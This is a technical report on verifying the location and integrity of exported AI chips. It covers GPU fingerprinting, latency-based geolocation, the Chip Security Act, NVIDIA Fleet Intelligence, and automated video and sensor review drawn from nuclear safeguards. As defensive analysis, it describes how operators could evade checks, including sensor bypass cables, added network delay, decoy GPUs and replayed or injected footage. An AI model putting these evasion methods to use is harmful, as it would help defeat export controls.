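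The experiment also showed that GPU sharing can contaminate a baseline even without tampering. In earlier runs, a supposedly idle GPU reported 99% utilisation because the cluster had given part of it to another user's job. The researchers solved this by reserving whole GPUs, but a cloud provider that shares its GPUs among customers may be unwilling to do so.

The L40S is a data-centre GPU, so the measurements apply more directly to data centres than to battery-powered cameras. The controller is harder to transfer, because a chip like NVIDIA's B200 gives off roughly three times as much heat as the L40S and only the manufacturer could build a controller into its package.

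### Recognising an individual GPU

A serial number in a report doesn't prove which GPU sent it, and an operator can copy a stolen signing key to another device. A fingerprint based on tiny manufacturing differences between chips would be harder to transfer. *DRAWNAPART* (2022), by Laor and colleagues, measured speed differences between a GPU's processing units through a web browser and used them to distinguish computers with nominally identical hardware.

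In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) developed a fingerprint for AI chips and tested it on 24 NVIDIA H200s. Each H200 has 132 processors that can work in parallel. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each processor reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The value a thread reads shows its place in the order in which the threads reached the counter, which depends on small timing differences within the chip. The fingerprint is the combined list of these values from many rounds.

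To prevent replay of earlier responses, the verifier uses a new random number, called a seed, for each check. The seed determines the competing threads and their starting delays. Before the sale, the manufacturer or verifier records the GPU's fingerprints for many secret seeds.

The researchers ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, using eight runs as the record and two for checking. To compare fingerprints, they added up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. The closest recorded fingerprint belonged to the right GPU in 98.8% of single checks. When they ran each check twice and used the better match, the result was right every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. At 98.5% accuracy, a check of 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,500 wrong matches. A larger fleet also contains more GPUs that happen to have similar fingerprints.

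Choosing the closest match is also a different task from detecting a substitute, because an unregistered GPU still has a closest match among the registered ones. To reject it, the verifier needs a limit on how far a fingerprint may differ from the expected GPU's record. Tee and Happel found that fingerprints from one GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would reject some genuine GPUs.

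Recording enough seeds seems practical. One check a day for five years would require 1,826 seeds. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so running each seed eight times would take about 12 hours per GPU. It is less clear whether the record would stay valid that long. Tee and Happel haven't established that fingerprints stay the same over a GPU's lifetime, after transport or a restart, or across a range of temperatures. In the example of the opened server, a change in the fingerprint after the restart would therefore be hard to interpret.

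Another method has better evidence of short-term stability. It measures how many clock cycles each processor needs to fetch data from different parts of the GPU's memory system. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) repeated the measurement 358 times over six hours on a fully loaded RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. Access took roughly 350 cycles on average, and the measurement for each processor typically varied by only 0.09 cycles.

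They then distinguished this GPU from another with 100% accuracy, but the two were different models. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) compares two GPUs of the same model, the data-centre L40. Their average delays were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the patterns of delay across their processors differed, with a correlation of 0.63. A classifier told them apart every time. After an hour at full load, the pattern on the one GPU retested had a correlation of 1.000 with its earlier measurement. But two GPUs are too few to show that every L40 is unique, and an hour is too short to show that the pattern stays stable over a GPU's working life.

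The same kind of measurement can reveal that a chip has been swapped for a different model. Alpay and Alpay found that the H200's processors fall into two groups of 66, with a delay of about 31 cycles for reaching memory on the other side. The B200 has two groups of 74, and the older V100 has no such division.

Another check uses the results of ordinary calculations. Computers round off long decimals, so the order in which a GPU adds numbers can change the last digits of the result. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* describes experiments with dozens of combinations of hardware and software. In nearly all cases, repeated runs on one combination gave identical results, while different combinations differed in consistent ways. A verifier could repeat some of the operator's calculations on known hardware and look for a mismatch, though a software update might also cause one.

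None of these checks would find the bypass cable, because the GPU beside it is still the original one.

### Checking a location by network delay

The time a chip takes to answer a trusted server limits how far the chip can be from that server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond and has to go there and back, so a reply after 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 km. With several servers, each limit draws a circle around one server, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

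Alpay and Alpay tested this on a rented B200. Using 168 measuring points around the world, they placed it within 44 km of the data centre the provider named and rejected all 11 false locations. The closest measuring point had a delay of 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 79 km at the speed of signals in fibre. They call this speed a conservative choice, but radio signals travel about 50% faster, so the radius should be 118 km if the operator might use a radio link.

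An earlier test on a different machine shows how much the method depends on nearby servers. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the measurements couldn't rule out that the machine, which was supposed to be in Sofia, was in Reykjavik.

A short delay proves that whatever replied is nearby, but a long one may only mean that the operator added delay. The operator can also use added delay to hide movement. An operator who adds 10 milliseconds from the start can later move the chip up to 1,000 km further away and remove the extra delay to keep the total unchanged. A verifier with a server close to the declared site can prevent this by requiring quick replies from the start.

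The operator could also leave a decoy at the declared site to answer the challenges. Alpay and Alpay argue that their fingerprint prevents this, since another GPU has a different pattern of memory delays. But the pattern doesn't depend on the challenge, so a decoy could send a stored copy. Tee and Happel's seeds prevent this, but their calculation takes 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that their method is secure only if nobody can speed up the calculation or simulate the chip quickly enough.

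Cost is a smaller obstacle. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports estimates that the method would need 100 to 500 new servers, each costing about $25,000 a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for all of them. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers that Google rents out.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. A company with an export licence would also have to inform the Commerce Department promptly if it received credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. Under the Senate text, attempts count as tampering, including "efforts to disable, spoof, manipulate, mislead or circumvent location verification mechanisms". The same wording covers other security mechanisms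 on the chip. A July 2025 draft at the House Rules Committee added "falsify" to the list.

This definition is broad enough to cover a false location reply from a chip that nobody has opened. But the exporter has to report tampering only once it has credible information, so someone has to detect the tampering first. The bill also gives the Commerce Department a year to assess whether chips need further security mechanisms.

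Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced the House version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025. According to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page, a committee later approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, and votes in both chambers were pending. In early September 2026, PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* page still listed the bill as in committee.

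Opponents have objected to the cost and the timetable. Transformer reported that industry bodies called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a feasibility study first. The bill would allow 180 days for implementation, but major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Supporters replied that NVIDIA's chips already contain the necessary keys and might need only a firmware update. Critics also warned that foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers if they distrusted tracked chips.

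### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has built its own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which relies on a program, or agent, that the data centre installs on each server. NVIDIA says the agent collects the GPU's power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory use and error events. It also records the server's processor, disk and network activity, along with its drivers and other software. The agent sends this information to a cloud service, where the owner can see a list of its GPUs and get alerts about their health. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service was available for free.

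Fleet Intelligence also checks the integrity of GPUs by attestation. NVIDIA says it does this cryptographically, using a remote attestation service and reference manifests, which list the values that genuine firmware should produce. However, NVIDIA's installation guide limits attestation to the Blackwell generation and newer. The service supports the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation. Even on Blackwell, verified firmware doesn't guarantee that the power and temperature readings are correct.

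NVIDIA designed all this for owners who want accurate information about their own equipment. In December 2025, NVIDIA called the service optional, described how it could find failing parts early, and stated that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The agent is open-source, as NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence agent* listing shows. Customers can therefore check what it sends, but a dishonest operator can also study it and build an altered version.

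NVIDIA was slow to confirm that the software would check locations. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that the software would estimate a GPU's country or region from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. When Heise asked NVIDIA about this for *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*, the company mentioned only health, integrity and inventory.

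On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool will verify which chips these providers have and where the chips are, for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one large training cluster contains.

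The requirement means that the software now has to withstand deliberate falsification, because a provider that has diverted chips has a strong reason to falsify its inventory, unlike an owner who only wants to find a failing fan. NVIDIA does not appear to have published detection or false alarm rates for tampering, or the results of any test in which the operator tried to deceive the agent.

### What a signature proves

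Even a perfectly protected agent could send false information. For example, the GPU with the bypass cable draws 349 watts, but its sensor measures only 314. Its original firmware records the sensor's figure, and the GPU signs the report with its own private key, so the report has a valid signature but understates the power draw.

A verifier can trust a chip's current readings only if the signing key is still inside the right chip, the firmware is genuine, and the sensor measures all of the current. A signature depends on the key being in the right chip, and attestation can check the firmware. Neither can check that the sensor measures all of the current, because a cable that carries some of it around the sensor doesn't change the firmware.

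The first assumption is also uncertain when the operator owns the building, because researchers have shown that physical access can undermine attestation on current hardware. According to Tee and Happel, a 2025 NVIDIA white paper explains that Confidential Computing, the set of security features behind the company's attestation, isn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks. That limit may be reasonable for a customer who rents a GPU from a reputable cloud provider, but a verifier who suspects the provider mainly needs protection from the provider itself, which has physical access to the hardware.

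To check the sensor, the verifier needs a second measurement that the operator doesn't control, such as its own meter on the cable that supplies a rack. Suppose a rack holds 72 GPUs that each draw 349 watts, or about 25 kilowatts together. If the operator bypassed one sensor, the GPUs' reported total would be 35 watts below the meter's reading. That difference is 0.14%, probably less than the meter's error, so the verifier would probably miss it. If the operator bypassed all 72 sensors, the difference would be 10%, which the verifier would detect unless someone had bypassed the meter too.

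## Automatic review of data-centre video

A power meter may reveal that someone has fitted a bypass cable, but it can't show who did it. A camera facing the rack can show who opened it, which part came out and how long the work took, and software can check these details against the maintenance order for the visit. The studies in this section all used footage from nuclear facilities and public places, not from AI data centres.

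### How nuclear inspectors use cameras

The IAEA relies on cameras between inspections because posting people at every site around the clock would cost too much. In 2011, it had about 1,000 cameras at 170 sites. By 2025, it had nearly 1,400, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

In a typical installation, two or more cameras cover an entire storage area, such as a pond for spent reactor fuel. The cameras take still images at intervals. If someone moves an item, it should appear in at least two images, so that inspectors can see which way it went. This sets a limit on the interval:

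T ≤ D / 2

where T is the time between images and D is the shortest time in which someone could move the item out of view. If moving a heavy fuel container takes at least ten minutes, one image every five minutes is just enough, though the IAEA prefers a wide margin. An older IAEA camera could store 150,000 images on one card. That would last 17 months at one image every five minutes, but less than two days at one per second.

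The current model has a 5-megapixel sensor and takes up to one image per second, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012). *A Radiation-Triggered Surveillance System for UF6 Cylinder Monitoring* (Curtis and Myjak, 2016) explains that the camera detects motion by dividing the image into tiles and comparing their average brightness from one image to the next. An image of 1,280 by 960 pixels has 4,800 tiles, each 16 pixels square. When the brightness changes enough, the camera saves that image, up to 8 earlier ones and up to 255 later ones.

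Alternatively, the camera can record at fixed intervals and leave motion detection to the review software. The inspector marks areas of interest in the image, leaving out walkways where possible, and sets a sensitivity for each. If the setting is too sensitive, the software counts shadows and reflections as motion. The latest software also plays footage from several cameras in sync, so an inspector can follow an object from one view to the next. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reports that feedback from inspectors who tested this software indicated that it would make reviews much shorter.

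Cameras work best in areas with little activity. In parts of uranium enrichment plants where people work day and night, motion detection produces thousands of files a month, and reviewing them can add a day or more to an inspection. Curtis and Myjak proposed triggering the camera by the radiation that uranium cylinders emit, so that people walking past wouldn't set it off. When they proposed this, they had simulated the detector's signal but had not tested the system at a plant.

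A data centre would need a similar way to tell work on hardware from people walking past. An electronic seal on the rack door could provide one, since the IAEA's camera can already start recording when a seal opens. The software could also check when a server stops sending telemetry.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, with 72 in each rack, fills about 1,390 racks. If each camera covered six racks and the verifier wanted to see both front and back, it would need about 460 cameras, a third as many as the IAEA has worldwide for nuclear monitoring. They would produce about 11,000 hours of footage a day.

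### From images to a human reviewer

Automatic review begins with object detection. A neural network draws a box around each person, server or trolley in an image and labels it. Researchers describe its accuracy by precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects it finds. Average precision summarises the trade-off between the two as the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

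AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

The software then tracks each object by linking its boxes across successive images. A simple tracker scores two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, and links them if the score is high enough. This works only if the images are close together in time. At ten images per second, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 cm between images. If the box around this person is 50 cm wide, the score is 36/64, or 0.56. At one image per second, the person moves 1.4 m, the boxes don't overlap, and the tracker has to use the person's clothing or predicted position instead. It may then confuse two technicians who pass each other in an aisle.

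Next, the software has to recognise actions, such as opening a door, sliding out a server or unplugging a cable. A single image is often ambiguous, because a hand on a connector looks much the same whether the person is plugging it in or pulling it out.

The result is a list of who did what, where and when, which the software can compare with the work order and the access log. Each record contains information that the others lack. For example, the access log shows whose card opened the door, and the video shows whether a second person followed the cardholder in.

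The work order is useful only if the operator can't write it afterwards to fit the footage. Curtis and Myjak describe a nuclear arrangement in which plant operators submit time-stamped declarations of cylinder movements to a secure database and can't edit them later. Inspectors check these declarations during visits. A data-centre operator could submit each work order in the same way before the work begins.

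If the video doesn't match the work order, a human reviewer should get the clip, the work order, and images from before and after the work. Errors accumulate across the automated stages that come before this review. If detection, tracking, action recognition and comparison each handled 95% of tampering events correctly, and their errors were independent, only about 81% of events would reach the reviewer.

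### Machine learning on nuclear footage

Reviewing one month of video from a complex nuclear facility can take an inspector several days. The IAEA and two American national laboratories tried to speed this up by training a neural network to find the large casks that hold spent fuel. In *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (2021), Thomas, Passerini and colleagues labelled 2,384 images from 23 cameras at five facilities. They trained the network on about 1,900 images and tested it on the other 475, where it reached an average precision of 92.9%.

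The 92.9% figure is an average precision, which covers a range of thresholds, so it isn't the share of casks the network found. The test images were a random sample, so the network had probably seen other images from the same cameras during training. The result therefore doesn't show how well the network would work at a sixth facility.

Finding a cask is also easier than working out what is happening to it. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) reported initial success with a second network that indicates when a cask enters or leaves a pool. They also proposed analysing footage as it arrives at headquarters, so that inspectors wouldn't have to wait for the results. By 2024 the system could flag cask movements in the review software and fill in part of the inspector's report. In *Tracking Spent Fuel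 Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) call it far more accurate than motion detection, but their summary of the work gives no figures.

*How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that a new tool reduced the number of events inspectors had to review over six months from 700 to 11, a cut of 98%. Inspectors are now introducing the tool at nuclear installations across the EU.

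The time saved may be less than 98%, because the remaining events may take longer to judge than the average one. The centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but doesn't report a miss rate. Even if all 11 events were relevant and the tool had missed none, the true miss rate could be as high as 24%.

The tool uses a separate model for each camera and area of interest. The developers' paper, *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026), explains that relevant objects and activities vary greatly between facilities. Each model combines a pretrained general vision network with a small yes-or-no classifier. To reduce the labelling work, the software selects the most useful images for the inspector to label and extends those labels to other images. An earlier paper, *Interactive Deep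 Model Tuning for Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues), notes that the inspectorates can't pay outsiders to label footage because it is sensitive.

Data halls may be easier in this respect, because rows of identical racks look much alike and a single model might work for many cameras. But the software probably wouldn't achieve the same 98% reduction there. In a nuclear store, most motion is irrelevant, and the software can discard it. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that replaces 14 a day has about 2,500 replacements in six months, and each is a chance to tamper. Software that only found the repairs would leave reviewers with far too much to watch, so it also has to judge whether each repair was done as ordered.

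### Learning what normal work looks like

One-class detection, which learns only from normal data, also suits video. Sandia developed such a method and passed it on to the IAEA, according to *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024).

In *A Deep Learning Method For Spatio-temporal Detection Of Atypical Activity*, Smith, Hannasch and colleagues (2021) installed two IAEA-type cameras at a Sandia irradiation facility and filmed people moving a container about 1.5 m tall into and out of a vault in the floor. They trained a neural network to predict the next image in footage of a container leaving the area, so a container coming in along the same path was atypical.

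The simplest of their scores is the mean squared difference between the predicted image and the real one:

e = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where N is the number of pixels, xᵢ the actual brightness of a pixel and x̂ᵢ the predicted brightness. A high score shows when something unexpected happened, and a map of the differences shows where in the image it was.

This resembles the data-centre problem because the abnormal event involved the same object and path as the normal one. But the test video contained only seven movements, three of them atypical, and included some footage from the training set. The researchers called the results promising but gave no detection rate. They also listed small, fast-moving objects as a subject for further work. A hand that covers 29 by 29 pixels takes up only 0.07% of a 1,280 by 960 image, so its effect on the average is easy to miss. Calculating the score separately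 for each area of interest would help.

Park, Won and Ahn report better results in *Safeguards-related event detection in surveillance video using semi-supervised learning approach*. Their model detected every abnormal event, without false alarms, in footage they had made at a facility connected with pyroprocessing, a method of treating spent nuclear fuel. But as in the circuit-board tests, the researchers had staged the events themselves.

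Some events look normal in every image and are suspicious only because of their timing. Gooding (2025), in *Characterizing Long-Term Behavior Patterns and Anomalies in Surveillance Videos*, gives the example of a container leaving a drying area at an unusual time of day or week. She calls detecting such long-term anomalies a significant and unresolved challenge, and proposes converting video into simpler sequences of numbers that software can search for daily or weekly patterns.

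Work orders would make it easier to detect unusual activity in data-centre video. If someone removed a server at 3 a.m., the software could check whether a work order existed for that time, instead of having to learn from months of footage that nobody normally removes servers then.

### Benchmarks and video-language models

Many public tests of video anomaly detection use obvious events. *Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (M.R., Makker and Ashok, 2019) uses UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos including fights, explosions and road accidents. Another common collection, UCSD Ped2, shows a walkway where cyclists and small vehicles count as abnormal among pedestrians. A detector can do well on either by reacting to violent motion or an unfamiliar object. The same detector could miss someone tampering with a monitoring device during a repair, because that person may stand in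 the right place, use the right tools and move no faster than usual.

The scoring of detection software can also mislead. Smith, Gooding and colleagues argue in *Anomaly Detection in Video Using Compression* that flawed evaluation criteria prevent meaningful comparisons between algorithms. Scoring each frame separately, a common practice, gives more weight to long events. Suppose a test contains an unauthorised server removal lasting 20 minutes and an act of tampering lasting 10 seconds. Software that detects only the removal still flags more than 99% of the abnormal frames, although it has missed one of the two events a verifier needs to detect.

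The nuclear tests resemble the task more closely, especially those that check whether people followed a procedure. Smith, Gooding and colleagues (2023), in *Compression-based Analytics for Efficiently Identifying Events that Deviate from Standard Operating Procedures*, applied data compression to this problem, partly because neural networks need so much computing power. A compressor of this kind learns which events usually follow one another, and uses few bits for a likely event and many for an unlikely one:

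bits = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the compressor gives the event. An event it expects half the time costs one bit, while one it expects once in a thousand times costs about ten. If technicians always close the rack straight after inserting a server, reaching for something else first would stand out even though the movement itself is ordinary.

Video-language models process both images and text, so a reviewer can describe an event in words instead of collecting examples of it. Some convert images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that a picture of a person carrying a server has a similar embedding to the words that describe it. The software can then search months of footage for images that match a phrase.

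Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, tried this at a nuclear safeguards training exercise. Their tools processed the images overnight, and the researchers presented the results on the last day. Participants liked being able to search with text, which suggests that the search was convenient but doesn't show how many relevant events it missed.

A text search also finds only what the reviewer thinks to search for. A model that processes a limited number of frames may miss a brief event. If it samples 32 frames evenly from a 20-minute clip, the frames are about 38 seconds apart, and an eight-second event has a 21% chance of appearing in at least one of them. Such a model is better used to describe a short clip that another method has already flagged, with a person making the final decision.

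False alarms are a long-standing problem in this field. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) lists accuracy and false alarms as the two problems shared by the two main uses of AI that the group considered, video surveillance and the verification of spent fuel.

### A repair with one extra step

Suppose a server fails in a rack that has a monitoring device near the top. The device is a grey box 10 cm wide that records the current in the power cable. The operator submits an order to replace the server between 10:00 and 10:30. The technician replaces it, but also spends eight seconds fitting a bypass cable beside the box. The camera takes one image per second.

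| Time | What the camera shows | Comparison with other records |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | One person enters the aisle | Access log shows one card |
| 10:04 | Rack door opens | Seal reports opening, order allows it |
| 10:06–10:18 | Old server comes out, new one goes in | Order allows it |
| 10:19 | Hand at the grey box for eight seconds | No order mentions the box |
| 10:21 | Rack door closes | Within the permitted time |

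The length of the visit can't be used to detect the tampering, because the eight seconds of tampering are about 1% of the time the replacement took, and repair times vary by far more than that. Software that checked only the door, the server and the schedule would approve the visit. To catch the tampering, the software needs an area of interest around the box and a rule that nobody may touch the box without the verifier's permission. The rule has to apply regardless of what is in the work order, because the operator writes the orders and could add "tidy cables near the power sensor".

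The touch appears in about eight images. If the camera took one image every five minutes, it would have less than a 3% chance of capturing the touch, although the server replacement would still appear in at least two images. The interval therefore has to be short enough to catch the quickest form of tampering. If fitting a prepared clip takes three seconds, the camera must take an image at least every 1.5 seconds to meet the IAEA's two-image rule.

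Resolution determines how much the reviewer can tell from those images. If the camera's view is 4 m wide at the rack and the image is 1,280 pixels across, each pixel covers about 3 mm:

| Object | Size | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rack | 60 cm wide | 192 |
| Technician's hand | 9 cm wide | 29 |
| Thinnest standard server | 4.4 cm high | 14 |
| Bypass cable | 5 mm thick | 1.6 |
| Character in a serial number | 3 mm high | 1 |

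The image can show a person's hand at the box, but probably not a cable that the person leaves there. Using all 5 megapixels for the same view would only double the number of pixels across each object. This camera also cannot confirm which server the technician installed. If software needs about 10 pixels to read a character, the view could be no more than 38 cm wide, so the technician would have to hold each serial number up to a second, close-up camera.

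These figures are for a camera pointed straight at the rack. Aisles in data centres are often little more than a metre wide, so a camera may have to point along the row. At 60 degrees from straight on, the rack appears half as wide and the hand covers about 15 pixels.

The technician's body is a bigger obstacle. If he is half a metre wide and stands half a metre in front of the rack, and the camera is 3 m from the rack, he hides a strip whose width is

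0.5 × 3 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.6 m

This is the full width of the rack. A camera behind someone working on the box would see his back. Curtis and Myjak recommend at least two cameras partly for this reason. In a data centre, the second could look down from above the rack. The software should also report how long the box was hidden, because someone could have touched it during that time. A deliberate obstruction or a false video feed requires separate checks.

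An innocent technician might touch the box too, perhaps to steady himself or move a cable. If this happened in one in ten of the 14 daily replacements, reviewers would receive about 510 false referrals a year. At ten minutes each, that is a manageable 85 hours or so of work, but a real case among them would be easy to dismiss. Mounting the box half a metre from the nearest server, or behind a sealed cover, would make innocent touches rare and the remaining alarms more credible.

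Other evidence can help the reviewer decide. If the rack's power readings drop by a tenth at 10:19 and stay low while the rack does the same work, the technician probably did more than brush against the box. If the readings don't change, an inspector can photograph the box at the next visit and look for the cable.

### Closed servers and work elsewhere

A camera facing the rack records only the outside of a server. If a replacement server arrived with an altered circuit board, the video of its installation would look the same as video of an honest repair. When a technician opens a server on a workbench, his hands and the lid could hide the board. More cameras over the bench would help, but a probe or a replaced chip might still be too small to see.

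The verifier can deal with part of this by tracking where each server has been. If a server leaves the cameras' view for 40 minutes on its way between the rack and the bench, it needs a new inspection unless an intact seal shows that it stayed closed. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA also combines two devices, such as a seal and a camera, chosen so that no single fault or trick can defeat both.

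Data-centre cameras don't help detect tampering at a repair shop or a site the verifier doesn't know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an earlier IAEA system focused on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. After Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. The stronger version also relies on tips from national intelligence agencies, and Baker found no known major failures. For AI chips, a verifier would similarly need to account for every server that leaves a monitored hall, including those the operator says it has scrapped.

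## Checking that video and sensor records are genuine

A reviewer who looks for a hand at the grey box has to trust the camera, but the camera is in the operator's building. The operator controls its power, its network cable, the lights and everything in front of the lens. The same applies to power meters and temperature sensors. An operator who can't avoid being recorded may therefore try to falsify the recording. This can happen in four ways:

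| Failure | Camera | Power sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Someone covers or turns the camera | Someone disconnects the sensor |
| Alteration | Software erases a technician from the images | Software lowers the readings |
| Replay | The verifier receives last week's footage | The verifier receives last week's readings |
| Staging | The camera films a photograph of the rack | A cable carries current around the sensor |

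A check that detects one kind of fake record may miss another. For instance, a signature reveals changes made to an image after the camera signed it, but a camera pointed at a photograph will still produce a validly signed image. None of the experiments in this section took place in an AI data centre.

### Covered, blurred and moved cameras

Software detects that a camera has been covered, defocused or turned by comparing new images with a reference from normal operation. Mantini and Shah (2023) describe the usual signs in *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection*. Covering the lens makes edges disappear and narrows the range of pixel brightness. Defocusing softens the edges, so neighbouring pixels differ less. Turning the camera leaves the edges sharp but shifts them, and the software can measure the shift by aligning the new image with the reference.

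The camera in the repair example is 3 m from the rack, and its view is 4 m wide and 1,280 pixels across. Turning it by one degree would shift the image by about 17 pixels but barely change the average brightness and sharpness, so the software has to check the alignment to detect the turn.

Changes in lighting cause many of the false alarms, since switching off a lamp changes almost every pixel. A large object near the lens can also look like a cover. Many systems gradually update the reference image to follow the light, but tampering can then become part of the reference, as it can with any updated baseline.

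Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, addressed this by never adding an image that raised an alarm to the reference. Their detector reports a cover when the average difference between neighbouring pixels falls below 45% of its normal value and the average brightness changes by a moderate amount. Further rules suppress alarms caused by lighting. They tested it on 80 short sequences for each of five conditions, which they created with software, and compared it with a simple method that measures how far each image differs from the reference:

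| Condition | Alarms, their detector | Alarms, simple difference |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4% | 31% |
| Change of lighting | 10% | 100% |
| Covered lens | 94% | 99% |
| Scene replaced by another | 49% | 100% |
| Camera moved | 4% | 96% |

The simple method catches nearly all tampering, but it would also raise an alarm whenever someone switched on a light. The new detector avoids most of these false alarms but misses moved cameras, which it wasn't designed to find.

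Results were much worse on UHCTD, a public collection of surveillance video from two cameras, to which researchers had digitally added the effects of covering, defocusing and moving the camera. Neural network predictions published with the collection labeled 86–88% of the tampered images from one camera as tampered, but also 28–29% of the normal ones. On the same camera, Ma and colleagues' detector flagged a smaller share of tampered images (2.8%) than of normal ones (4.9%), though most of the tampering was of kinds it was not designed to detect.

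They also trained a neural network on two days of footage from one camera. In later footage from that camera, the network detected 89% of tampered images with a false alarm rate of about 5%. On the other camera, it detected no tampering at any threshold with that false alarm rate. A verifier should therefore expect to calibrate the software for each camera.

Their own detector raised no false alarms in nine hours of other untouched footage. The true rate could still be one false alarm every three hours per camera, or about 3,600 a day for the 460 cameras that might cover a large cluster. They also point out that no public collection of continuous video contains physical tampering, as opposed to tampering added by software.

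Video of a data hall should be easier to check than video of a street because the racks don't move and the lighting can stay constant. The verifier could require the operator to leave the lights on, and could inspect any hardware that was hidden while the video was dark or blurred.

### Signatures and hash chains

Disconnecting or covering a camera is easy to notice, so a careful tamperer may keep the video running and change its content. *SurFi* (Lakshmanan, Bang and colleagues, 2019) describes two demonstrations at hacker conferences. In 2013, researchers exploited a flaw in a camera's web interface to replace the live video with an image of an empty room. In 2015, others took over the network cable between a camera and its control room without breaking the connection.

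If the camera digitally signs its data internally, any change made to the data on the cable can be detected. A message authentication code (MAC) also detects changes and takes less computation, but the sender and receiver share one secret key, so anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. Under a treaty, the host state could then accuse the inspectors of fabricating evidence. With a signature, the inspectors need only the public key, which can't be used to forge one.

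A signature in a separate file can get lost when someone copies or converts the video. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking*, hid a complete signature in the colour information of the video itself. They could verify it in 99.3% of 1,000 clips, and none of 1,000 attempts with a wrong public key succeeded. But they designed the signature to survive resizing and rotation, so a valid signature doesn't prove that every pixel is unchanged.

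Signing each image separately doesn't reveal missing images. A hash chain does. A hash is a short code, often 32 bytes, that software calculates from data and that changes unpredictably if the data change. The camera calculates each new hash from the latest image and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(imageᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone deletes, changes or reorders an image, every later hash changes. A camera that takes one image per second and signs its latest hash once a minute protects 60 images with each signature.

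The operator could still delete the end of the chain, so the camera should send each signed hash to the verifier immediately. With a 64-byte signature on each 32-byte hash, 460 cameras would send only about 44 kilobytes a minute. The images can stay on site until an inspector asks for them, and the operator can't change them without being found out.

### Why replay defeats a signature

An old image still has a valid signature. Suppose the verifier asks for an image on Monday, and the operator saves the camera's reply. On Tuesday, the operator disconnects the camera and sends the saved reply while someone works on the rack. The table shows the messages with a signature alone, and with a random number that the verifier chooses for each request:

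| Message | Signature alone | With a fresh challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, verifier to camera | Request for an image | Request with the number 4821 |
| Monday, camera to verifier | Image A, signature on A | Image A, signature on A and 4821 |
| Tuesday, verifier to camera | Request for an image | Request with the number 9375 |
| Tuesday, operator to verifier | Image A, signature on A | Image A, signature on A and 4821 |
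| Verifier's check | Passes | Fails, because the number is wrong |

A real system would use numbers too long to guess or to repeat by chance. A timestamp from the camera's own clock is weaker, because an operator who can reset the clock can record images on Monday and have them dated Tuesday.

Challenges also work with hash chains. If the verifier sends a number at 10:00 and the camera includes it in the chain, it must have calculated every later hash after 10:00. If the next signed hash reaches the verifier by 10:01, the images recorded in the chain between the number and that hash must have existed by then. These two limits give a trusted time that doesn't depend on the camera's clock.

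A signature that covers both the images and a fresh challenge shows when the camera processed the images, but not when its sensor captured them. In an ordinary camera, the image sensor sends pixels over an internal link to a processor. A tamperer who opens the camera can feed old pixels into that link, and the processor will sign them with the current challenge. *Implementation of an Image Tampering Detection System* (2024) cites several demonstrated attacks on such links, including intercepting the data with a device and using electromagnetic interference to alter images without opening the camera.

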